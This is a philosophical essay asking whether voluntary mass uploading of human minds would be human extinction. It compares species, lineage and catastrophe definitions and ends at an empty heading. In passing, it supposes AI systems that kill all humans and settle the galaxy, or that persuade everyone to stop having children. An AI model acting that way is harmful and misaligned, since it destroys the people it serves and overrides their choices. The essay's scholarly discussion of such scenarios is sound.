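# Voluntary Mass Uploading and Whether It Would Be Human Extinction

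## The scenario and the three questions it raises

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would move a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Instruments would record the structure and workings of the person's brain, and a program would reproduce them closely enough to think, remember and decide as that person does. The word *upload* can mean either the act or the resulting mind. Most writing on the subject is about the individual, and whether that person would survive and the mind on the computer would be conscious. Mass uploading raises further questions about the species. If enough people upload, there may eventually be no *biological humans* left, meaning living members of *Homo sapiens* with organic brains and bodies.

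Suppose uploading works, costs little and is open to anyone. People with terminal diagnoses go first. Their families keep talking to them, find them recognizably the same, and follow some years later. Others hold back for decades, in towns that still have hospitals, schools and work, and nobody threatens them or cuts off their water. Eventually they too decide, one at a time and for their own reasons, that they would rather live as uploads. Births of biological children dwindle and stop, and finally the last person with an organic brain uploads. No biological humans remain, but there are billions of minds on computers who remember having been human, keep up their old languages and quarrels, and would not think that humanity had died out.

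*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, surveys technical work that might lower the risk of AI causing human extinction. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction partly because it seemed more concrete and easier to agree on than "global catastrophe". But they also listed debates they would not take up, including whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations of humans (uploads) go on running. Two earlier authors had prompted this question: Hans Moravec, who in 1988 described people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds, and Robin Hanson, who in 2016 imagined an economy where emulations, selected and modified for useful work, do most of the jobs. Critch and Krueger left the question unanswered because they suspected that the answer would make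 little difference to most present-day safety research, though they allowed that it could become important.

Another passage in their report is relevant to the scenario, although they do not connect the two. They sort AI systems by how much room the systems would leave humanity to save itself. The worst kind would make the world unsurvivable, so that nothing people did from the day of deployment could prevent extinction. But Critch and Krueger note that humanity could also die out in a habitat that stays livable throughout, "if the extinction is somehow willful". People might continue on a path to extinction even though they could stop at every step, including the last. Critch and Krueger say that this may be a very important consideration, then set it aside. They advise readers who care about the distinction that they may often need to read "human extinction" in the report as shorthand for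 "involuntary human extinction".

For humanity's end to be "willful" in Critch and Krueger's sense, humanity must have been able to prevent it and failed to do so, but nobody need have wanted or even foreseen it. In the scenario, each person decides only about their own life, and no one ever votes on whether there should still be biological humans in two hundred years. Mass uploading could therefore be willful in this sense even if nobody chose that outcome for humanity as a whole.

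### Three routes to an upload

A chatbot can already imitate a person's manner, but an upload would have to do more. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write exactly like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), suggests also testing whether the model carries the particular memories or connection strengths of one individual. A model that doesn't is a generic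 brain, not an upload. The uploads in the scenario pass both tests by stipulation.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three ways of making an upload. In *destructive uploading*, technicians freeze the brain, work through it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. The brain does not survive the scan. Many expect this method to become feasible first, and current laboratory practice supports that expectation. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers map a brain's wiring by chemically fixing the brain after death, cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and imaging each section, typically with an electron microscope.

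*Gradual uploading* replaces the brain a piece at a time while the person stays awake and functioning. In Chalmers's version, a tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to behave like it, and then replaces it. The process repeats until no original neurons remain. At the end, the biological brain is gone, just as it is after a destructive scan. This is one reason Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that a person would survive either both methods or neither.

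*Non-destructive uploading* scans the brain and leaves it intact. It would take something like a hospital brain scanner that could record the activity of single neurons and synapses, and Chalmers saw no prospect of such technology in the near future. In his thought experiment, Dave is uploaded this way, and the next day there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave on the computer. BioDave will naturally think that he is the original and DigiDave is a copy. Chalmers uses this case to develop an argument that an upload may never be the same person as the original, and he admits he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

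No one can take any of these routes today. The largest whole-brain wiring map so far is of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons, and its reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest sample mapped in such detail is roughly a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. A wiring map is also not enough. Scientists have the full wiring of a millimeter-long worm but still have not been able to emulate its brain activity, as Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that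 it had uploaded a fly, but its head of engineering soon conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

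For the species, the choice of route matters only for how biological humans are counted. Their number rises with births and falls with deaths and with every upload that uses up a living brain. A destructive upload takes one person off the count on a definite date. A gradual upload also takes one off, but over hours or years, with no obvious moment at which the person stops being a biological human. It can even be unclear whether the person has stopped being one. Chalmers mentions a variant in which the devices pass a neuron's work by radio to a computer elsewhere, so a human body might go on eating and breathing while a machine in another building did its thinking.

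Non-destructive uploading leaves the biological original alive, so BioDave gets up the next morning and goes to work. If all eight billion people uploaded this way, there would be eight billion biological humans, as many as before, and eight billion uploads. The biological population would end only later, if the originals died in the ordinary way and left no children.

Births matter on the other routes too. A society where everyone raises a family and then uploads destructively at seventy never runs out of biological humans. The scenario therefore occurs only if people decide both to upload and not to leave a biological generation behind. If people put off the destructive scan until they are dying anyway, uploading barely reduces the biological population. The population then dies out almost entirely because too few children are born, as it would with non-destructive copies.

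### Classification, value and wronging

Someone who objects that the scenario is "the end of the human race" may be making one or more of three claims.

The claim might be about *classification*, meaning that this is a case of human extinction. In the *species sense*, humanity is extinct when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. In the *lineage sense*, it is extinct only when neither humans nor any successors that count as their continuation exist. Once the last organic human body has gone, humanity is extinct in the species sense. Whether it is also extinct in the lineage sense depends on what makes a successor a continuation and whether uploads qualify. Another question is which sense people have in mind, or should have in mind, when they talk about preventing human extinction.

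Or the claim might be about *value*, meaning that the outcome is bad, or at least worse than if biological humans had carried on. Classifying the outcome as extinction or survival does not settle this. Someone could accept that the species is extinct and regret nothing, since everyone who mattered is still around, or could believe that humanity lives on in its uploads and still think that it has made a dreadful mistake. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the neuroscientists whom the McGovern Institute asked about uploading, grants that a detailed enough simulation of a brain could in theory be conscious. She still does not think that she would be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer, because she values her body and her connection to the natural world. If she is right about what makes a life worth having, the uploads' being conscious would not be enough to make the outcome good.

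The remaining possibility is a claim about *wronging*, which means that someone has a complaint against someone else. An outcome can be bad without anyone being wronged. When a language dies because the children of its last speakers each preferred to use another one, many people count it as a loss, but few would say that the children wronged anyone. Conversely, a thief who spends stolen money better than its owner would have may leave the world no worse off, but the owner still has a grievance. With mass uploading, the people who might have a complaint include those who uploaded without understanding what they were agreeing to, and *holdouts*, who decline to upload when most others have.

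Critch and Krueger's shorthand shows how easily the questions merge. If "human extinction" means involuntary extinction, then a fully voluntary end of the species is not extinction, and it stops counting as a concern before anyone has asked whether it would be bad. They do not draw that conclusion and are only explaining how to read the phrase. But their definition makes extinction depend on consent, while most people use the word to describe who is alive.

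### Four cases

Four versions of the end of biological humanity help to keep the questions apart.

| Case | What happens | What refusing would mean | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free case | Everyone uploads by choice and well informed | A good biological life | Uploads |
| Pressed case | Everyone uploads by choice | A poor or untenable life, because others have uploaded | Uploads |
| Forced case | Someone uploads everyone against their will | Nothing, since refusal has no effect | Uploads |
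| Childless case | Everyone freely chooses to have no children | Having children after all | No one |

The free case is the basic scenario, and each of the other cases changes something about it. The forced case has the same result without the consent. The same minds run on the same computers, and the same cities stand empty. Anyone who calls only the forced case extinction must therefore hold that consent affects whether a species has died out. If someone thinks the forced case is worse, the reason has to be how the result came about.

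In the childless case, everyone still consents, but people live out their lives without having children, and the last of them dies leaving no uploads or other heirs. If this strikes someone as a catastrophe and the free case does not, the uploads must be making the difference, and that person needs to explain what makes them so valuable. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two cases may also differ in whether people die early. Nobody does in the childless case, but if a destructive upload kills the person and starts up a replica, the free case involves billions of early deaths.

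The pressed case differs only in what happens to people who refuse. People who upload sign the same forms, and an observer at the clinic might notice nothing unusual, but employers and services have switched to uploads, and a holdout can no longer make a decent living. Both cases could occur in one history, if early uploaders had every alternative and late ones had hardly any. Critch and Krueger's category does not distinguish between the two cases, because the pressed case is also willful extinction so long as humanity acting together could have halted the process, even if no single holdout could have.

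## The view that it is extinction because no biological humans remain

People who hold this view argue that if everyone uploads voluntarily, humans are extinct because no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. A species exists only as long as it has living members, so the dodo would still be extinct even if the last dodos had been content. For the same reason, they think it makes no difference whether the last humans consented to uploading.

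The same point applies to humans who stop having children. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, imagines a superintelligent AI that uses honest philosophical arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, so the species dies out over about 120 years. Torres is inclined to think that nothing would be bad about this ending, but still calls it extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also uses the word for its goal. It asks everyone to stop having children and rejects any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. The movement's name would be a contradiction if extinction had to be involuntary, yet people readily understand it.

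So consent is no reason to deny that voluntary mass uploading is extinction. The existence of the uploads might still be a reason, but anyone who calls only the childless case extinction has to say that uploads are human or that they count in place of humans.

The usual biological definition of extinction needs a small change to cover voluntary uploading. According to IPBES's *extinction*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, a species has gone extinct when all its individuals have died. If an upload is the same person who was scanned, then perhaps nobody has died, and *Homo sapiens* is not extinct under this definition even though it has no living members. Biologists have not had to consider this problem because death has always been the only way to leave a species. One could argue that the organism died even if the person did not, which is plausible for a destructive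 scan but less so for gradual uploading. It is easier to leave death out of the definition, as Torres does in a minimal definition on which human extinction has occurred if humanity had members at one time and has none at some later time. Leaving the species then reduces its membership just as dying does, so the view no longer depends on whether uploading kills people.

### Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity

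In *'Humanity'*, a paper for the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns suggests that a random person asked what humanity is would probably say something like "all living human beings". She doubts that many people would stick to this under questioning, and gives three cases to show why.

In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. The species has survived. A total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, would say that a few good lives are better than none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and that people who work on preventing extinction would not be much comforted that a few happy people had survived. She admits that nobody can say how many humans make up humanity, and takes this as further evidence that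 counting them is the wrong approach.

In *The Stupid Virus*, everyone stays alive but loses the ability to reason. They still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language, art, music or science. In *Hell on Earth*, people can still reason, but they all live wretched lives, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns expects most people to say that humanity has not really survived in either case.

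If humanity consists of what humans can do, such as reason, make art, discover things, form friendships and flourish, then it could continue even if no humans remained. Finneron-Burns imagines that everyone uploads into robots or other machines. The uploads think, have emotions and go on making discoveries. They catch no diseases, feel no physical pain and may have far more free time than we do. By that definition, humanity has survived and perhaps improved.

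Finneron-Burns rejects that result. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if any of these is lost. Uploads have no human bodies, so humanity ends when they replace us, even if they can do everything humans can. She adds that on her account, intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

The three cases support this conclusion less than they seem to. In each, the bodies are still there and something else is gone, which shows at most that bodies are not enough for humanity to survive, not that they are necessary. A reader could agree with Finneron-Burns about all three and still define humanity by its abilities, a definition that would include uploads. She is aware of this gap and says that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain what is so special about them.

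It is also doubtful that the cases are about extinction. "What's the point?" is a question about value. Someone might think that the couple in *Last Man Standing* have no future worth having, and that *Hell on Earth* is worse than an empty planet, without thinking that humanity has gone extinct in either. Taken literally, the definition has the odd result that humanity could be extinct while eight billion people lived under a world tyranny, and would return from extinction without any births if the tyrants fell. It seems simpler to say that humanity survives in these cases but has lost much of what made its survival worth wanting. Finneron-Burns considers a similar reading when she discusses the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that we have reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state. She finds it unclear whether Frick regards flourishing as part of what humanity is or only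 as what gives it value.

On the second reading, the definition reduces to the plain species sense, so voluntary mass uploading is still extinction. The extra conditions can only make extinction come earlier. If the last few hundred holdouts were too few to sustain any science or culture of their own, Finneron-Burns would have to say that humanity had ended before the last of them uploaded.

### Whether bodies matter, or only matter to us

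To explain why it should matter that humans do these things, Finneron-Burns borrows a distinction between objective and subjective value from "The Human Prejudice", an essay by the moral philosopher Bernard Williams. Objectively, she argues, it makes no difference whether humans, robots or some other species do the reasoning and the singing. It may still matter *to us* that humans do, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. On this view, advanced AI and intelligent aliens, however gifted, do not belong to humanity because they are not part of our species.

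This shows only that bodies matter to us, but that may be enough to justify a good deal. Parents can reasonably care more about their own children than about cleverer ones down the road, without thinking that their own matter more objectively. Similarly, someone today who is dismayed by the thought of a world without human bodies is not making a mistake, even if the uploads would be happy.

In the free case, however, it is hard to say who "we" are. By the end everyone has uploaded, well informed and with a good biological life available. Any kinship they felt with human bodies was not enough to keep them in one. If bodies matter only because they matter to us, they would seem to matter less as uploading spreads, and perhaps not at all once the last person has uploaded. A defender could answer that someone can choose to upload without being indifferent to the species. A farmer may sell the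 family farm because he can't face another winter there, and still be sorry that it is gone. The defender could add that people alive now can care about what happens after their deaths, whatever later generations think. I think both answers are right, but they support regret, which the uploads may not share.

Kinship is also a poor guide to who counts as human. A daughter whose mother has uploaded would probably feel closer to her than to a stranger with an organic brain. If feelings of kinship decide who counts, her mother is still human. Finneron-Burns could reply that the daughter is wrong about who her kind are, but that reply would need some basis other than kinship.

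### How forecasters would score the free case

Forecasting questions need definitions set in advance so that someone can later decide who was right. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 1,800 people made forecasts, and their combined estimate was 1%. The rules define humans as biological creatures who either descend from people of around the year 2000 through a chain of live births or could have viable offspring with those people. They explicitly exclude AIs and "ems", or emulated minds.

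In the free case, the Metaculus question would therefore resolve as yes if everyone uploaded before 2100, but not if even one person remained biological.

Mass uploading would also count as extinction under the rules of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and would do so sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters, and its questions about the probability of extinction set the threshold at a population below 5,000. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, gives the definition of "humans" for two related questions, on the year of extinction and the number of future births. The definition closely follows the Metaculus rules, but a creature also qualifies if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify it as *Homo*. A forecaster who expected everyone to upload in 2300 should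 therefore have given 2300 as the year of extinction, however good they expected the following centuries to be. If the same definition applies to the 5,000 threshold, voluntary mass uploading would count as extinction even if 4,999 people who had refused to upload were still alive.

A threshold like this makes sense for a nuclear war or a pandemic, since a population can be too small to recover. Torres puts the minimum viable population, below which a species lacks the genetic diversity to persist, at 150 to 40,000, so 4,999 scattered survivors of a war might be doomed. But the holdouts in the free case have hospitals and billions of uploads who could help them, so biological humans might count as extinct under the tournament's threshold thousands of years before they died out, if they ever did.

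Another definition has a similar problem. Jhrosenberg reports it in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts about the institute's research. Under this definition, it is an existential catastrophe if the human population stays below one million for at least a million years. If "human" means biological human, a population of half a million biological humans living contentedly alongside the uploads for that long would count as a catastrophe.

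Consent might matter, though only indirectly, to one of these questions, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), which concerns the cause of the decline as well as its size. If people uploaded because they wanted to, a judge might well deny that AI had caused the population to fall, even though it had fallen.

These rules don't prove what extinction is, since people wrote them so that strangers could settle a forecast. But the Metaculus rules do show that someone thought about emulated minds and deliberately left them out. Unlike the plain species sense, they would still count descendants who had evolved into a new species as human, however strange they looked, as long as there was an unbroken chain of live births. They might also count someone who had gradually replaced their whole brain with devices but kept the rest of their body, because that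 person could still have children with a person from the year 2000. If everyone uploaded like that, the question might have to resolve as no.

### Successors and pseudoextinction

Biologists use the term *pseudoextinction* for a species that ends by changing into another, over many generations, until taxonomists give it a new name. The old species has no living members, but its line never broke off, and the date of its disappearance can be partly a matter of naming. The standard example involves a group larger than a single species. The non-avian dinosaurs are gone, but birds, which descend from dinosaurs, survive.

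Finneron-Burns mentions a human version in a footnote. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not think humanity had gone extinct if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species of *Homo*, probably with greater abilities. This is awkward for her own definition, because she uses "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*. She could accept the evolved descendants by requiring only a body of human descent, but then she would no longer be defending the species itself.

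Mass uploading could not be a pseudoextinction in the strict biological sense, because the new species would have to descend from the old one through reproduction. Uploads are not produced by reproduction and have no genes, and since taxonomists classify organisms, uploads could not form a daughter species. The population also ends differently. When one species evolves into another, each generation keeps having children, whereas under voluntary uploading births dwindle and stop.

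Resemblance does not make up for this. Paleontologists sometimes find fossils that look like the return of a vanished species but belong to unrelated animals that evolved a similar shape. They call these an *Elvis taxon*, after the singer's many impersonators, and the original species stays extinct. It would be unfair to describe uploads that way, because an upload resembles a particular person as a result of copying that person's brain. It even has the person's memories, which no child inherits. The upload therefore has a real line back to the human, but not a biological one. Whether that line can stand in for descent matters for the lineage sense of extinction. It makes no difference to the species sense, because even a pseudoextinct species has no living members.

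Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines *terminal extinction* as *Homo sapiens* disappearing forever, and *final extinction* as its doing so without leaving successors. In *normative extinction*, it leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The childless case is both terminal and final. The free case isn't final, but that is little reason to favor it, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including a machine that kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever. Whether the free case is a normative extinction depends on what successors ought to have. If they need only consciousness, then it isn't one, provided the uploads are conscious. It is one if they also need a human body, as Finneron-Burns in effect requires.

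Torres draws these distinctions because the word "extinction" can hide a disagreement. Two people may both say that we must prevent human extinction when one wants to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other would gladly see a better species replace it. Torres (2025) claims in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take human extinction to mean that our species disappears entirely and forever. Torres offers no survey for this, but it seems likely, and it gives a practical reason to prefer the species sense. A company could promise to prevent human extinction while planning for a world without biological humans. If most listeners took the promise to be about their own species, the company would have misled them.

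### Does species membership track anything we value?

Nick Bostrom, who counts any intelligent life that originated on Earth as humanity, argues that there is no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. Biologists often define a species by who can breed with whom, and it is hard to see why our concern for the future should be limited to beings who could breed with us. People admire each other for qualities such as wit, kindness and courage, and by stipulation the uploads have as much of these as their originals had.

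The best reply is that an outcome can count as extinction without being bad. If we wiped out the parasites that cause malaria, they would be extinct, and nearly everyone would be glad. If "human extinction" applied only to outcomes in which something valuable had been lost, nobody could sensibly ask whether human extinction would be bad, because it would be bad by definition. If the term means only that the species has died out, that question stays open, so calling voluntary mass uploading extinction is not by itself an objection to it.

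Some of them also think that the species itself is worth keeping. Finneron-Burns, discussing a different argument, points out that people can value the Great Sphinx of Giza and want it to last without wanting any more sphinxes. I think they would also not be much consoled if it crumbled and someone put up a perfect replica. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, says more generally that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to persist. If people value humanity in this way, they are attached to a particular thing with a particular history, so pointing out that the uploads have all the same good qualities does not answer them.

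This seems to me the most plausible basis for regretting the free case. It is much weaker than Finneron-Burns's claim that intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction. Accepting that claim means ranking a world of billions of uploads with friendships, music and science no higher than an empty planet. Neither kinship nor attachment to the species supports such a ranking. The ranking would be easier to defend if the uploads were not conscious, but the reason would then be their lack of consciousness, not their lack of bodies.

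All four cases are human extinction in the species sense. In the childless case the species ends with the last death, and in the free, pressed and forced cases it ends with the last upload. Pressure and force may give people a grievance, but they don't affect whether the species is extinct. If extinction has to be permanent, the childless case differs from the other three because it would leave nobody to bring the species back. Uploads could keep human DNA or frozen embryos and restart the species a thousand years later, so on the day the last person uploaded, nobody could be sure that *Homo sapiens* had gone for good.

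## The view that humanity survives in its uploads

Uploads descend from humans through scanning instead of birth, and people who think that humanity survives mass uploading hold that this kind of descent is enough. They can concede that *Homo sapiens* has no living members by the end of the free case. They say that the thing we have reason to fear losing is something other than the species, and that the uploads still have it.

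The best argument for this view compares uploading with evolution. Suppose nobody ever uploads, and humans go on having children for two million years, until their descendants belong to a different species. Few people would call that a catastrophe or mourn humanity as extinct, even though those descendants would remember none of us, speak no language we know and perhaps find our music unbearable. If they would still continue humanity, uploads seem to have a better claim to do so, since they would keep their memories and lose only their organic bodies.

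Someone could object that our evolved descendants, unlike uploads, would come from us by an unbroken chain of births. But births presumably matter because they have been the only way for humans to leave anyone behind, and uploading would be another. This reply won't satisfy someone who is attached to the species for its own sake, though they should also be sorry about the evolved descendants.

Nick Bostrom defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life in a 2013 paper on existential risk. He writes that if our species evolved, or used technology to modify itself, until it no longer met the biological criteria for *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense. This way of thinking is not limited to enthusiasts for uploading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that advanced AI will kill everyone, has made clear that his view does not depend on preserving biological humans, according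 to *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of opinion on whether and how humanity might be succeeded.

### Moravec's two kinds of heir

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought that humans inherit both genes, which pass from parent to child, and culture, which passes through speech, books and, lately, computers. A person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, but much of what the person learned is lost at death. Culture still depends on human bodies. Moravec predicted that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture will then be able to pass from one generation of machines to the next without us.

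Moravec accepts that the human species will not survive. He writes that the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but says in the same passage that what awaits us is not oblivion. He regards the machines as our children, and parents do not usually think of being outlived by their children as annihilation.

Most of the heirs Moravec imagines were never human. He turns to uploading because he finds it disappointing to think of living for eons only to have ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries to us in baby talk. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes how a person might join these machines through gradual uploading, with the patient testing each step. A robot surgeon writes a program that models the top layer of the brain. The patient presses a button to let the program take over from that layer, releases it, and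 presses it again. If it feels the same either way, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and moves down to the next layer. At the end, the patient wakes in a new body.

Moravec offers two ways for humanity to outlast its species, and each needs its own defense. Someone could accept an uploaded surgical patient as one of us but feel no kinship with a robot descended from factory machines. The view that humanity survives voluntary mass uploading depends only on accepting the patient.

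In a *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser (1989) thought that Moravec was in effect asking us "to transform our taxonomy at the roots". At least for uploads, the argument requires less than this. Taxonomists can go on classifying organisms as they do now, and the argument needs only the premise that their categories were never meant to record what people would want to last.

Some people now talk of uploading as a substitute for having children. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they belonged to the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead. This confuses preserving a person with creating a new one, since an upload of a seventy-year-old woman is not her daughter. If the uploads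 in the free case never made any new minds, humanity would survive only as the same few billion people getting older. That would still be survival, since a population that loses no members doesn't need new ones, though it might stagnate.

### What has to last

If the survival of the species is the wrong test, the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe suggests another. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation of the word "humanity". Ord singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can set out to do what is best. He adds that if we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word should include them. Uploads easily qualify because, by stipulation, they decide as their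 originals did and so still respond to moral reasons.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves revises the proposal that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Humanity must die out some day, if only because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction can count as the catastrophe. She also objects to the word "species". Humans are special from an impartial point of view, she argues, because of their intelligence and high capacity for well-being. Our replacement by other beings with these qualities therefore need not be a catastrophe, whether they were enhanced posthumans, AI systems or a rival species that had mutated.

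She then considers "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" as a replacement and rejects it. People who had moved to other planets would not be extinct, and if everyone here died, an unrelated alien civilization would not make up for the loss. This leaves the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. If the uploads are conscious, the free case does not fit this description.

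Greaves, like Bostrom and Ord, is defining a catastrophe. All three can accept that a biologist could correctly list *Homo sapiens* as extinct after mass uploading. Their arguments support the claim that mass uploading is not the kind of extinction we have reason to prevent. This is a weaker claim than "humanity has not gone extinct" seems to be, but it addresses what most people who worry about extinction would want to know.

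These definitions also fit a common way of talking about humanity as a single thing that lasts over many generations. Finneron-Burns, who rejects the idea that humanity could continue without human bodies, notes that Ord writes as though humanity would remain the same thing even if everyone alive were replaced by different people. If humanity can survive the complete change of people that happens every century or so, it would be odd if it could not survive the same people changing what they are made of.

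### Human extinction and total extinction

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on extinction. According to *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), the question was whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, Bostrom's category.

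William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the invited guests, expected the word "extinction" to confuse people, so he distinguished two kinds. *Human extinction* happens when the number of *Homo sapiens* and other members of the human lineage falls to zero. He explicitly included descendant species, posthumans and human uploads in that lineage. *Total extinction* happens when no Earth-originating intelligent life remains. Human extinction could therefore happen without total extinction if AI took over and built a civilization, or if gorillas later evolved higher intelligence and built one.

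Uploads prevent both kinds of extinction. MacAskill's lineage and Bostrom's category differ over minds not copied from humans. Suppose a system designed to run factories kills everyone and settles the galaxy. On MacAskill's definition, humans are extinct. Bostrom would not have to call it extinction, because the system is intelligent and came from Earth. He could still call it an existential catastrophe, because his definition of existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of life's potential.

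Taken literally, the four definitions sort the possible heirs as follows.

| What has to last | Uploads | AI that we built and that replaces us | A species that becomes intelligent after we are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Count | Counts | Counts |
| Humanity and any moral agents we give rise to (Ord) | Count | Counts if it is a moral agent | Does not count |
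| Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life (Greaves) | Count if sentient | Counts if sentient | Counts if sentient |
| The human lineage (MacAskill) | Count | Does not count | Does not count |

Greaves regards Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent. They are equivalent for uploads, but not for the clever gorillas, because we would not have given rise to them. Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of "humanity or its descendants" for this reason, and notes that Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

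The wider the category, the less it means to say that humanity has survived. If the factory system would also have counted, then the uploads' survival means only that something intelligent still exists. MacAskill's narrower definition gives the uploads a claim to count as humanity that the factory system lacks, so it better supports calling the free case survival.

The human lineage does have an unclear boundary. Moravec expected uploaded people to share and merge their memories until each of them remembered mostly other people's experiences, and he wanted to include uploaded elephants and whales. It is unclear whether a mind that was partly whale would belong to the human lineage. But biological descent has unclear boundaries too, and the uploads in the free case are still far from merging in this way when the last biological human joins them.

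### Why consent makes no difference

These definitions imply that consent makes no difference to whether humanity survives, though writers who favor them seldom mention this. Survival depends only on who exists afterwards, what they are like, and in some cases where they came from. Voluntary and forced uploading end with the same uploads, so if humanity survives one, it survives the other.

A lineage depends on history, but only on where its members came from. The children of a forced marriage, for example, are as much their grandparents' descendants as any other children.

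So in the lineage sense of extinction, humanity goes extinct only in the childless case, even though everyone in that case did as they wished. It survives in the free, pressed and forced cases, although in the forced case someone committed an enormous crime against every person alive.

Many readers will recoil from that result, and some will decide that the definition must be faulty. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* had a similar reaction. If a splinter group of enhanced superhumans wiped out everyone else, the commenter writes, the survivors would be our murderers, and it is hard to think of a murderer as a worthy successor. If humanity gradually turned into something else, that would not be bad in the same way, even if taxonomists called it extinction.

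The forced case is different because nearly all the survivors are victims. A government that deports an entire people at gunpoint does them a terrible wrong, but they have not died out, and telling them that they had would be a further insult. The uploads in the forced case are in much the same position, and can sincerely say that the wrong was done to them. If the scan killed their originals, they are more like the orphans of a massacre, who still carry on their families' line.

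We can test whether the recoil is about extinction by changing the wrong while keeping the population the same. Suppose that a century later the uploads have come to like their new lives and forgive whoever uploaded them without their consent. Their forgiveness might well affect how we judge the culprit, but it could hardly bring humanity back from extinction. If it couldn't, then the lack of consent didn't make humanity extinct in the first place, and a reader who thought it did was confusing whether humanity went extinct with whether people were wronged.

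Some of the recoil from forced uploading remains. Moravec observes that an uploaded mind with enough widely scattered copies would be very unlikely to die permanently. Uploading everyone by force and storing the copies on several planets could therefore be an excellent way to prevent extinction in the lineage sense, and a planner who cared only about that would have a reason to do it. The planner's mistake would be caring about nothing else. But people sometimes speak as if preventing extinction took priority over everything, and the forced case is a good reason not to treat it that way.

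Moving from extinction to a broader idea of catastrophe does not clearly help. Greaves thinks the concept of extinction is too narrow because it leaves out disasters such as a permanent world tyranny, and she leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. On that definition, the crime of uploading people by force might count for very little if the uploads then lived well for a billion years. She allows, though, that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could also count as a catastrophe. Anyone able to upload eight billion people against their will would also probably already have the power to impose a world tyranny, which would be a catastrophe on her definition whatever happened to people's bodies.

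The 2025 debate's definition of extinction raised a cruder version of the problem. It implied that if conscious AI systems killed all humans and then lived good lives, this would not be extinction. *Announcing* calls the scenario odd but treats the result as "a feature not a bug" for the purposes of the debate. It suggests that anyone who thinks the outcome bad and likely could take it as a reason to favor work on improving the future over work on preventing extinction. The killing would then count as making the future worse, not as extinction. Forced uploading could be treated the same way.

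### Cotton-Barratt's objection

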